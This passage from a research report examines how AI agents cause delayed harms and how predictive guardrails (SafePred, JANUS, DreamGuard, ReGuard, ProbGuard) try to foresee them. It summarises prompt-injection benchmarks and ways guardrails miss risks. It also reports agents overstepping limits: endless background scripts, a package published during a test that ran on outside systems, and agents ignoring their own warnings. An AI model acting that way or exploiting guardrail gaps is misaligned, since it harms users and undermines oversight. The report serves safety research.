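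Anyone who can correct the data before the consumer reads it can prevent the effect. The consumer can also prevent the effect by postponing the read, but only if someone warns them. After the read, correcting the original may not be enough, since the consumer may have saved a copy or already acted on the data.

An incident in Microsoft's cloud involved both problems. Microsoft pointed two internet domains at inactive name servers as a final check for hidden users. Programs called resolvers get a domain's address from its name servers and store it for a limited time. Services that depended on the domains therefore worked at first and failed only as the stored addresses expired and resolvers had to look them up again.

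Microsoft reversed the change within minutes of finding the cause, but recovery took longer because resolvers had also stored the new, useless answers. This was probably the 23 April 2024 incident, for which Microsoft (2024) reported more than two hours of disruption to its cloud services in China.

Here the storage time limits both how long failures can be delayed and how long recovery can take. Suppose every resolver keeps answers for an hour. A check one minute after the change would find nearly everything working, and the last failures would begin almost an hour later. After the correction, some resolvers could keep using the wrong answer for up to another hour.

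Microsoft's check revealed hidden users but caused an outage. Switching something off briefly reveals only the consumers that try to use it during that time. In the retention example, making the old rows unavailable for an hour would reveal nothing unless the quarterly report ran during that hour.

Sometimes the data passes through another program before it reaches the consumer. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a change to database permissions. Because of the change, when another process regenerated a file from the database, the file was too large for the program that read it. Checking the permissions alone would have found nothing wrong, and checking one event ahead would have covered the new file but not the program that failed to read it.

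Agents can affect consumers they know nothing about. In another of Shapira and colleagues' case studies, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email setup instead, which left the email in the online mailbox. The next day, Ash described this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A day after that, the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for supposedly stealing credentials. The consequences were trivial, but Ash could not have found the other agent by checking its own jobs or settings.

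Consumers may also run software that an agent publishes. The agent can withdraw a package from a public site, but it can't remove copies that people have already installed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a package published by one of its models during a test had run on 15 outside systems.

The table compares what someone could have found in each case immediately after the action, without knowing what would happen later.

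| Action | Trigger | Delay | What a check at the time could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash starts two background scripts | None needed | None, but the scripts have no end | Two endless loops among the running processes |
| Flux sets up a cron job | Clock | Until the next scheduled run | A recurring job with no end date |
| Microsoft pauses gateway updates | The restriction expires | Until the expiry date | The restriction, but not the later surge |
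| A customer's change produces faulty data at Front Door, 7 October 2025 | Engineers clean up by hand | 2 days | The blocked data |
| Customers' changes produce faulty data at Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Servers free old memory | About 5 minutes after the servers apply the data | Healthy servers that already held the faulty data |
| Google releases new quota checks | A policy with blank fields | 14 days | Working servers, and code that had never run in production |
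| Microsoft points two domains at inactive name servers | Stored answers expire | Up to the storage time | The new entries, but not everyone who depended on the old ones |
| Cloudflare changes database permissions | A program reads the regenerated file | Until the new file reaches the program | The new permissions |
| The agent cuts the retention period | The cleanup job runs | 11 hours | The number 30 and the job's schedule |
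| The same change | The quarterly report reads the table | Almost 20 days | The report's need for 90 days of rows, if someone had recorded it |

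## How predictive guardrails for language-model agents look ahead

A predictive guardrail has to predict a delayed effect before the agent takes the action that causes it. Its predictions cover a limited period, and how it handles the time after that matters most for delayed effects. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter requires its predictions to end in a set of states proven to be safe. None of the guardrails below has such a set. Their substitutes range from a few sentences written by a language model to a learned estimate of whether the agent can still avoid failure. The results below come from each system's own developers, while Zhao and colleagues found in independent tests that such guardrails don't always make agents safer.

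### SafePred: a summary in place of later steps

SafePred, the guardrail by Chen and colleagues, protects agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its world model is a language model that receives the current screen as text, the proposed action, the task, a list of written safety policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. In a single call, it predicts the screen right after the action and the action's effect on the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle or changes something irreversibly. It also lists the policies that these consequences would violate.

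The algorithm works as follows at each step:

1. The agent proposes one or more actions. In the experiments it proposed one at a time.
2. The world model predicts the consequences of each action and lists the violated policies.
3. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score.
4. If any action scores no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out one of those actions. In the paper's worked examples, the threshold is 0.7 and the risky actions score 0.8.
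5. Otherwise, the world model writes advice, the agent revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The published algorithm doesn't specify what the agent does if every attempt fails. In that case, Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter follows the rest of the old plan and then the fallback policy.

Chen and colleagues have the model predict a summary of the future instead of each step, for two reasons. Language models become less accurate when they base predictions on their own earlier predictions. A prediction of limited length also can't cover every later step at which the environment may change or an attacker may insert instructions. The first concern is justified, but a summary isn't necessarily more accurate than a chain of predictions. It replaces many guesses with one and leaves no intermediate states to check. The second concern applies to the summary too,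 because the model writes it before the later changes happen.

A language model can use general knowledge about computers to foresee the harm in the paper's examples, the deleted logs and the changed Python version. It would probably also foresee that cutting a retention period to 30 days would delete older rows. But SafePred can block the change only if the deletion violates a policy. Its general policy requires each action to serve the task, and this change does, because the user asked for disk space. Unless someone has written down that a report needs 90 days of rows, the guardrail may predict the deletion correctly and still approve the change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that vague policies can cause the guardrail to fail even when its predictions are accurate.

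### What SafePred's tests count as long-term

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. In WASP, attackers hide instructions in web content to try to take over a web agent, an attack called prompt injection. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, some with prompt injections and others in which the agent may cause harm without an attacker. The agent used GPT-4o, and the world model was Qwen3-Max. They compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail.

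| | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: agent followed the policies | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| OS-Harm: agent completed the task | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP: agent followed the policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: agent completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long.

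The largest gains are on WASP, but Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk, along with the prompt injections in OS-Harm. Their long-term cases are 44 OS-Harm tasks (22 tasks in two versions each). These tasks include editing a shell's startup file, changing file permissions, partitioning a disk, deleting slides, sending a confidential spreadsheet, and repairing programs where the agent might hard-code the expected test results.

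The selection criteria cover actions that make future problems harder to detect, replace the real goal with a metric, create a security risk that isn't immediately visible, or make human review harder. None of the criteria requires the harm to be delayed. No task name in the list mentions logs or a Python version. The paper presents two cases in detail that it describes as long-term, but in one of them the guardrail stops an edit that would have broken a program as soon as the agent saved the file.

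Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the results on these 44 are:

| Guardrail | Followed the policies | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
| A general safety prompt | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred without its long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |

The last number corrects an error in the paper, which lists SafePred's completion rate on the long-term tasks as 35%. That is its rate on all 100 OS-Harm tasks. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total, including 24 of the 56 short-term ones, so it completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%.

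The long-term prediction therefore accounts for three more tasks without a violation and one more completed task. Chen and colleagues expected improvement, but differences this small could be due to chance. A plain safety prompt prevented as many violations, but the agent then completed almost no tasks. Chen and colleagues note that current benchmarks lack delayed and cumulative harms, so these experiments can't show how well SafePred would handle them.

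Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 predictions by larger models. With it, the agent followed the policies in 94% of OS-Harm tasks. The training predictions came from OS-Harm too, so this result doesn't show how the small model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

### JANUS: learning from how a run continued

SafePred relies on what a language model already knows about consequences, whereas *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to anticipate them. In its leading example, an agent has set up a lighting workflow in the game engine Unity that depends on a certain graphics driver. For a later task, the agent plans to install a newer driver, which would break the earlier workflow. The guard has to detect this conflict between the two tasks before the agent installs the driver.

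The training data come from runs simulated entirely by language models. Some models write a task and describe the available tools, another acts as the agent, and another generates the tools' responses. A reviewer model discards unsuitable runs. Xiong and colleagues then split each remaining run at important decision points into the part before the decision and its continuation. GPT-5.5 labels the first part safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarizes the continuation. This gives 75,180 training examples.

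The guard then learns two tasks by reinforcement learning. In anticipation, it sees only the first part of a run and writes several possible summaries of the rest. In adjudication, it gives several safety verdicts based on each summary. A verdict earns a reward for the correct label and the correct format. A summary earns

(1 − λ) × similarity to the real continuation + λ × average reward of the verdicts based on it

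with λ = 0.5 in the main version. This rewards summaries that are both accurate and useful for the decision. Both parts matter. With rewards for similarity alone, agents protected by the guard completed only 35% of harmless tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 68% for the main version. With rewards for usefulness alone, they completed 39%.

At every step, the trained guard, VANGUARD, writes a summary, gives a verdict, and blocks the action if it judges it unsafe. Xiong and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks, where it reduced the average share of runs with a harmful outcome from 39.7% to 7.1%. The largest drop, from 84.2% to 7.5%, was on LPS-Bench, which tests long-term planning. On AgentDojo, agents completed as many harmless tasks with VANGUARD as without a guard. The paper's headline gain of 15.9 percentage points is over the average of six other defenses. With the best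 of these, the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, an average of 16.0% of runs had a harmful outcome, 8.9 points more than with VANGUARD.

Experiments on three of the benchmarks suggest that anticipation contributes to this result:

| Version of the guard | Average share of harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| VANGUARD | 7.2% |
| No summary during use | 12.3% |
| No anticipation during training | 14.9% |
| Summary of the real continuation | 5.2% |

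The guard still missed some harm when it was given a summary of how the run actually continued. Better forecasts alone would therefore add at most about two points here, and any further gain would have to come from better assessment of the predicted outcomes.

Early warnings were less reliable. The average was 28.0% when the guard was given only the first quarter of each run, and 17.5% when it was given half. On LPS-Bench, one of the other guards did better with only the first quarter. So much of the protection comes from evidence that appears late in a run, when an agent may already have made the change that matters.

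VANGUARD's forecasts have no fixed length, but its training examples end when the simulated runs end. A language model simulates the tools in those runs, so a cleanup job scheduled for 02:00 would delete rows only if the run continued past 02:00 and the model included the job. The guard can therefore learn about effects after the session only from other language models' predictions.

### DreamGuard: warnings a few steps ahead

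*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes its predictions in numbers rather than words. A small neural network condenses the run so far into a fixed number of values and predicts how the proposed action will change them. It uses this prediction to calculate two scores, one estimating whether the action itself will cause harm and the other whether the run is approaching a harmful action.

The approach score has an explicit horizon of three steps. During training, its target is 1 at the harmful action and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and zero at all earlier steps. The network combines recent approach scores with the harm score, so that weak signs of danger can add up. It then lets the action pass, holds it, or blocks it, but doesn't suggest a safer one.

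The paper illustrates a long-term risk with an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link to it. The harm builds up over several steps, but it still occurs with one of the agent's own actions. In the retention example, the agent doesn't perform the deletion itself. Annotators could mark the changed setting as the harmful step only if they knew about the cleanup job and the report.

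On SafetyDrift, a benchmark for risks that build up gradually, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and gave false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. On three other benchmarks, it intervened in 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and gave false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. Its successful early interventions on SafetyDrift came an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful action. Its training labels extended only three steps ahead, so some of these warnings must have come at steps where the target was zero.

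DreamGuard's main advantage is speed. It took 25 milliseconds on average to make a decision, compared with about 10 seconds for SafePred in the same tests. In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, 35 of 48 risky cases ended safely with DreamGuard, compared with 9 without a guardrail. The agent completed about 90% of the harmless tasks, down from 94%.

Lin and colleagues also mention SafeMCP (2026), which, like SafePred, has a language model reason about how the environment will develop. The phrase "proactive power regulation" in its subtitle suggests that it focuses more on how much an agent can do than on single risky actions.

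### A learned value in place of a terminal set

The guardrail closest to the predictive safety filter is ReGuard, from *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025). When it flags an action as unsafe, it substitutes another, because refusing to act can also be dangerous.

An engineer first defines a margin ℓ, which is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. For a shopping agent, it could be the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a state is then

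*V* = max over all policies of (min over all future times of ℓ)

*V* is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent does its best to avoid failure. If *V* is zero or more, some policy keeps the system safe forever. For the braking car, the margin at each moment can be measured as the distance to the wall. The best policy is full braking, and the car is closest to the wall when it stops, so *V* equals *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), as in the braking example.

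The value function can do the work of a terminal set because the states with *V* ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set. If the environment isn't random, the value of a state equals

max over actions of min(ℓ in the next state, *V* of the next state)

If the value *V* is at least zero now, some action leads to a safe state where *V* is also at least zero. With an exact *V*, a filter would need to look only one step ahead. It could approve any action that keeps the system in the set of states where *V* is at least zero, and otherwise take the action with the highest value. This set would also be the largest possible one, so the filter would never intervene unnecessarily.

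Pandya and colleagues train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate these values from a text description of the situation. A learned estimate no longer comes with a guarantee, because it may be positive in a state from which failure is unavoidable, and approving even one such state can cause the failure. In a random environment, the paper's equation also averages over the possible next values, so the average may be good even when a few outcomes are disastrous.

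The training method introduces another error even if the model learns perfectly. To make learning stable, it uses a discount factor γ of 0.99 and gives each action the value

*Q* = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, *Q*′)

where ℓ is the margin in the next state and *Q*′ is the value of the best action there. Suppose the margin is 1 until a failure and −1 from then on, whatever the agent does. An action *n* steps before the failure then has the value 1 − 2γ<sup>*n*−1</sup>. This is positive for *n* ≥ 70, so the guardrail would approve an action even though failure is certain 70 steps later. The exact value function has no horizon, but the discount brings one back.

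In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a road with two obstacles, and the model can only steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows how often each model reached the goal or failed when it did all the steering:

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, with exact data on the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
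| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, without training for this task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard was almost perfect at recognizing states from which the version with exact data could stay safe. But when its own fallback policy would have failed after an action, it recognized the danger only 56% of the time. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its fallback policy. A proper terminal set excludes this error because engineers prove that the set is safe under the specific policy that will take over.

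When the guardrail supervises another driver, the monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough for the fallback policy to prevent the failure. Pandya and colleagues trained a comparison monitor to recognize only whether the next action would immediately cause a failure. Combining this monitor with a good fallback policy hardly improved the results, because it raised the alarm too late for the car to avoid the obstacle. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driver tested.

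In the e-commerce test, the agent had to get a shopping cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, and the small model ReGuard is based on succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is too small to show much about the method.

For the retention example, someone would first have to build a simulator that includes the cleanup job and the report. Pandya and colleagues list the need for reliable simulators as a limitation. If each step lasted a few seconds, the deletion would also fall far beyond the discount's effective horizon.

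Even the exact value function would wrongly rate the state at 15:20 as safe, because an agent that kept acting could still restore the setting, but the session is over. The value function describes a control-invariant set, meaning the states from which an agent can stay safe if it keeps acting, which is not enough for an agent that is about to stop.

### ProbGuard: the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state

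ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard, estimates the probability that an agent will reach an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability becomes too high. To make the estimate, it sorts situations into a limited number of symbolic states and builds a Markov chain from how often one state follows another in recorded runs.

This calculation doesn't need a limit on the number of steps, and the short description by Lin and colleagues mentions none. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state *i*. It is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for states from which the chain can't reach one. For all others,

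*x<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>*

where *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability of moving from *i* to *j*. A computer can solve these equations directly, without simulating any steps.

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of causing harm, a 10% chance of finishing its task and an 89% chance of continuing. The probability of harm within five steps is 4%, but the probability of harm at any time before it finishes is 1/11, or about 9%, so a five-step lookahead misses more than half of the risk.

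In this chain, however, the "finished" state counts as safe forever. If the recorded runs stop when the agent stops, the data can't include any harm that happens later. In the retention example, sessions that cut the retention setting would end in the same state as harmless ones, and the calculated risk would be zero. To capture the deletion, someone would have to keep recording after the session and define states that distinguish a table with 365 days of rows from one with 30.

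| Guardrail | Unit of the horizon | What stands at its end | Are effects after the session represented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | One agent action, then the rest of the task as a whole | A verbal summary, judged against written policies | Only if the model mentions them, and they count only if a policy covers them |
| VANGUARD (JANUS) | Agent steps, up to the end of a simulated run | A safety verdict based on a predicted summary | Only if the simulated runs included them |
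| DreamGuard | Agent steps: one predicted, and warning labels up to three steps before the harm | A combined risk score with a threshold | Not as events, but the label of an action could take them into account |
| ReGuard | Simulator steps, unlimited in theory but limited by the discount in training | A learned estimate of whether the agent can still avoid failure | Only if the simulator includes them, and the estimate assumes that the agent keeps acting |
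| ProbGuard | Transitions in a Markov chain, with no limit needed | The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state | Only if the recorded runs continue after the session |

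## How well language-model agents foresee later consequences

An agent about to cut the retention period in the running example can go wrong in three ways. It may make no prediction about what the cleanup job will do with the new number. It may predict wrongly, for example that the new period applies only to future rows. Or it may predict the deletion correctly and change the setting anyway. A more accurate world model would fix only the second failure. The first requires a check that runs automatically, and the third requires something that can block the action.

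### Safety with and without predictions

Zhao and colleagues tested four acting models in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital office work with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. IS-Bench consists of household tasks, such as pouring water near a power strip. Each agent worked in three settings:

- Without predictions, it simply acted.
- With advisory predictions, it could ask a world model about a planned action and was free to ignore the answer.
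- With enforced predictions, a guard consulted the world model before the agent acted and blocked actions that looked too risky. The agent then had to propose another.

The world model was normally the same language model as the agent. The table shows the results for office work, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The safety score falls with each breach of the rules, so a score of 85 doesn't mean that 85% of the runs were safe.

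| Acting model | Safety, no predictions | Safety, advisory | Safety, enforced | Task completion, no predictions | Task completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforced predictions raised the safety score of all four models, but GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Advisory predictions made two models slightly safer and the other two slightly less safe.

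The household results were more mixed. With enforced predictions, the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM, and hardly changed for the other two models.

Some of these differences are probably noise. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the advisory world model, yet its share of safe successes was 22%, compared with 27.5% when no world model was available. That gap must come from chance or from the mention of the tool in its instructions. In office work, Zhao and colleagues report three baselines for Qwen3.5-27B without predictions, which range from 76.8 to 78.8. Most of the differences reported for the advisory world model in office work are not much larger than this 2-point spread.

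The effect on token use is clearer. In office work, agents required to make predictions used 6.31 times as many tokens per task as agents that made none. In household tasks, they used 3.15 times as many.

### Agents that don't ask

In the advisory setting, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of office runs and in at most 16% of household runs. In office runs, they changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a correction from an unsafe action to a safe one in at most 20% of cases.

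Some agents showed this reluctance even when exact predictions were available. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of the environment, where they could try any action before taking it. The agents solved grid puzzles, moved through rooms and controlled a robot arm. GPT-5 used the copy at least once in 21% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task.

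With the copy, the average success rate fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for the other two. The results were even worse when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting. Agents that simulated more often succeeded less often. Some kept replanning without making progress, but harder tasks may also have prompted more simulation.

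An agent exploring a room can sensibly skip simulation, because it can take a step, look around and step back. Simulation is more useful when a mistake can't be undone, and GPT-5 gained most from it in two games where this is the case. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake, where falling into a hole ends the game, and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The other models did not show this pattern.

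An agent's choice of what to simulate matters as much as its decision to use a simulation. Qian and colleagues observed that agents tend to use a simulation to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. In the retention example, an agent could simulate changing the number and running the tests, see them pass, and conclude that the change is safe. To foresee the later consequence, it would have to simulate the next run of the cleanup job.

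### Predictions that are wrong

A prediction about the cleanup job differs from most predictions about an agent's actions because the agent doesn't carry out the deletion. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the state of a text game and an action and asked for the next state. They measured its predictions of changes the action makes directly separately from its predictions of changes the environment makes by itself. For example, if a player turns on a tap, the action changes the tap from off to on, and the environment then fills the cup in the sink.

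When something did change, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the action's direct effects and at most 49.7% of the changes the environment made by itself. When it had to predict both in one answer, it often left out environmental changes that it got right when asked only about the environment. So part of the problem was that GPT-4 overlooked changes it was able to predict.

Without a written description of the game's rules, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 24.4% of the changes the environment made on its own, about half its best result with the rules. For a database, the equivalent would be giving the world model the cleanup job's documentation.

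GPT-4 is now an old model, and training has since improved predictions. *RLVR-World* (2025) used the same collection of games to train a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct prediction. Compared with ordinary training on examples, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points for states that stayed the same, but by only 8.9 points for states that changed. The best version got about a third of the changed states right. The paper doesn't separate changes caused by the agent from those caused by the environment, so its results don't show whether the gap that Wang and colleagues found has closed.

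Predicting more steps ahead can reduce the benefit of lookahead. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built WebDreamer, a web agent that imagines the result of each possible action before choosing one. They compared horizons of one, two and three steps on 100 tasks on real websites. Looking one step ahead worked best, with a success rate of 37%, compared with 26% for an agent that didn't look ahead. The benefit shrank with two or three steps. To imagine a second step, the model had to invent the agent's next action, and it often chose something helpful that wasn't possible on the page it had just predicted. As a result, every option seemed to lead toward success, which made it harder for the agent to choose between them.

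In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that trained models can do much better. They had agents complete tasks entirely inside a world predicted by a small language model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. For each environment, they divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that errors in the predicted world did not lower the success rate.

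| Environment | Next state predicted exactly | Average ratio over seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The TextWorld result qualifies the earlier calculation of how errors accumulate. At 70.6% accuracy per step, the chance of ten exact predictions in a row is about 3%, but most of the plans still worked. Different wording counts as an error in this test, and many real errors don't affect the outcome.

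In WebShop, the model had to guess which products a search would return, something it couldn't know from general rules. When Li and colleagues supplied the real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A guardrail might similarly benefit from querying the real list of scheduled jobs.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether world models can detect danger, whereas the tests above measured whether a plan still achieves its goal. They paused recorded runs at an action and asked seven world models whether that action, or a specific later one, would break a rule. The longest horizon was six actions including the current one, so it reached only five actions ahead.

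In such a test, high accuracy can hide missed dangers. Suppose that 10 of 100 actions break a rule. A model that flags only two of them and raises no false alarms is right 92% of the time, but its recall, the share of dangerous actions that it detects, is 20%. Zhao and colleagues found that for several models, recall dropped sharply after the current action while accuracy stayed fairly level. They plot these results without printing the values, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But recall recovered at later steps in some household tests, and it stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model of how agents' environments change, when that model judged the later action directly.

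Predicting each intermediate step wasn't consistently better or worse than judging the later action directly. For Qwen3.5-27B at the longest horizon, with the full rules, step-by-step prediction had higher accuracy but lower recall. In household tasks, missed dangers were a particular problem when the world model had only general safety advice or rules extracted from other tasks.

The test may be stricter than necessary for judging a guardrail. The world model had to assess the action at an exact position in the recording. If it predicted that an agent would publish confidential data at the fourth action and the agent did so at the third, its predictions for both actions would count as wrong. For a guardrail, a warning that is off by one step would be just as useful. The model also had to predict what the agent would do next, whereas the cleanup job in the retention example runs at 02:00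 whatever the agent does.

### Agents that know and carry on

To test whether agents use the content of predictions, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation of each risk with unrelated text about folders and documents. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

The predictions could still have been useful, because in four of the five alterations, including this one, the guard kept its original verdict on whether an action was risky and could still block actions on that basis. The result suggests that Qwen's safety depended mostly on the blocking and that the explanations mainly helped it find another way to finish its work. For Gemini, however, removing the explanations, damaging them or replacing them with unrelated text lowered both scores.

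The fifth alteration reversed the verdicts. Safety scores for the three models tested reached 87 to 100, but task completion fell to between 5 and 20. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with actual results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with ordinary predictions to 82.4, with no loss of completed work. The scores of Qwen and GLM fell by less than a point. All three agents still broke rules later in their runs. A test like this covers only the immediate result of an action, so it would show no problem with the retention change.

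In one household run, a guard correctly blocked a dangerous action but later allowed it. The guard stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and required it to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow switching off that strip, and the agent then proposed pouring again. The world model's output still listed the strip as live, but now scored the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was the goal of the task. The guard let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

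The largest gap between knowledge and action appears in a business simulation. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, a preprint from the company Oro AI, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models buy stock for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that received too little gradually ordered less over the following weeks. The agent could prevent this by switching on emergency purchases to cover any shortfall.

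The researchers examined 323 runs with such customers by nine of the models. In 69 runs (21.4%), the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. It also extended the protection to all customers within three days of writing this in only 12 runs (3.7%). The second figure understates how well some agents did, because an agent that protected everyone from the start had nothing to correct. But agents also often failed to act on their own demand forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases in which an agent had written one down, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount.

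Bansal and colleagues examined 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted that it needed more stock. The agents raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed the simulation with the missing orders included, the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by letting it continue from situations in earlier runs. Its ability to recognize the effects of empty shelves barely changed (84.7% before, 85.6% after), but it switched customer protection off again only once per 90-day run instead of 5.8 times. This is good evidence that a model's understanding and behavior can fail separately. The effect on profit was too uncertain to establish a gain.

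These agents had weeks of falling orders to learn from, so the study measures diagnosis more than foresight. By contrast, the agent in the retention example would see nothing unusual before the deletion. A correct prediction would also not be enough if the agent failed to act on it, as these agents failed to act on their notes and Ash failed to act on its own warning about endless scripts.

### Naming a consequence without simulating the steps

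The evidence against long predictions mostly concerns predictions of a particular sequence of events. A person can know that deleting logs may hamper a later audit without imagining each day in between. Chen and colleagues rely on this kind of knowledge when they have SafePred's world model summarize an action's long-term effects in a single answer, so the number of steps in between matters much less. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that language models may acquire such knowledge from ordinary text and that training on records of actions and their results can improve it.

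Agents sometimes use this knowledge without a separate world model. In one of Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, an agent had to decide how to handle a complaint about an event. It inferred that organizers could identify even an "anonymous" petition signer from the complaint's details and who had attended. In a household task, another agent switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

Even an imperfect prediction can help just before an action that can't be undone. In WebShop, paying ends the task, so a wrong purchase can't be corrected. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the world model predicted success. With up to four checks per task, all seven agents did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 61% to 65% and GPT-4-turbo from 18% to 27%. Allowing up to 50 checks was usually no better than a few. A guardrail could similarly save its most careful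 predictions for actions such as shortening a retention period.

General knowledge doesn't include facts about a particular company, such as the fact that the quarterly report needs old rows. It is also enough to imagine some harm from almost any action, but not to estimate how likely that harm is. A guardrail that blocked every action with a conceivable bad consequence would stop most useful work, as the general safety prompt did in SafePred's tests.

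### Effects after the recording ends

Little research has measured how often models can name consequences that arrive hours or weeks later. Zhao and colleagues take their labels from recorded runs and leave out any prediction whose target lies beyond the last recorded action. If a recording of the retention example ended at 15:20, the change would be labeled safe unless a rule prohibited it, and a world model's correct warning about the missing rows would count as a false alarm. Training on such labels could teach a model not to give the warning.

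Other benchmarks have similar limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents exceed their permissions, stops each run after five minutes or 35 turns. According to the paper, failures that emerge over days or repeated sessions may not appear. InfraBench's restarts reveal only the effects that a restart triggers.

Bansal and colleagues' simulation comes closest to scoring the effects that continue after an agent's run ends. The model starts a new conversation on each of the 90 mornings, with only its notes and the business records carried over, so many effects outlast the session that caused them. At the end, the grader subtracts an estimate of the sales the business will lose over the next 28 days because of dissatisfied customers, and writes off stock that will spoil before anyone buys it. An agent therefore can't improve its result by neglecting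 customers or overstocking in the final week.

Bansal and colleagues' simulation scores profit rather than safety, covers only one type of business, and has the agent return every morning until the simulation ends. CEO-Bench, which they cite, also studies delayed effects of business decisions. None of the safety tests described above simulates what happens after an agent has reconfigured a computer system and stopped. Such a test could run a simulated company's scheduled jobs for another month and then check the data. Its designers would have to include the quarterly report in the simulation, just as Bansal and colleagues had to specify how customers react to short deliveries.

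## What must hold when an agent stops acting

Language-model agents often miss consequences only a few steps ahead, and little research has tested them on consequences that arrive weeks later. Restricting the states in which an agent may stop would make safety depend less on predicting these consequences. The braking car's filter, for example, accepts only plans that end where the car can still stop, and it doesn't predict the rest of the journey.

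### The argument by premises

The following argument is this report's own, although it borrows the terminal set from Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter.

1. A check covers only the effects that fall within its horizon.
2. Some effects of an agent's actions occur after that horizon and after the session.
3. Once the session is over, the agent is not there to correct them.
4. The safety constraints still apply at that time.

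An agent should stop acting only if the state will stay safe without it, or if another controller, either a person or a program, has taken over and can keep the state safe.

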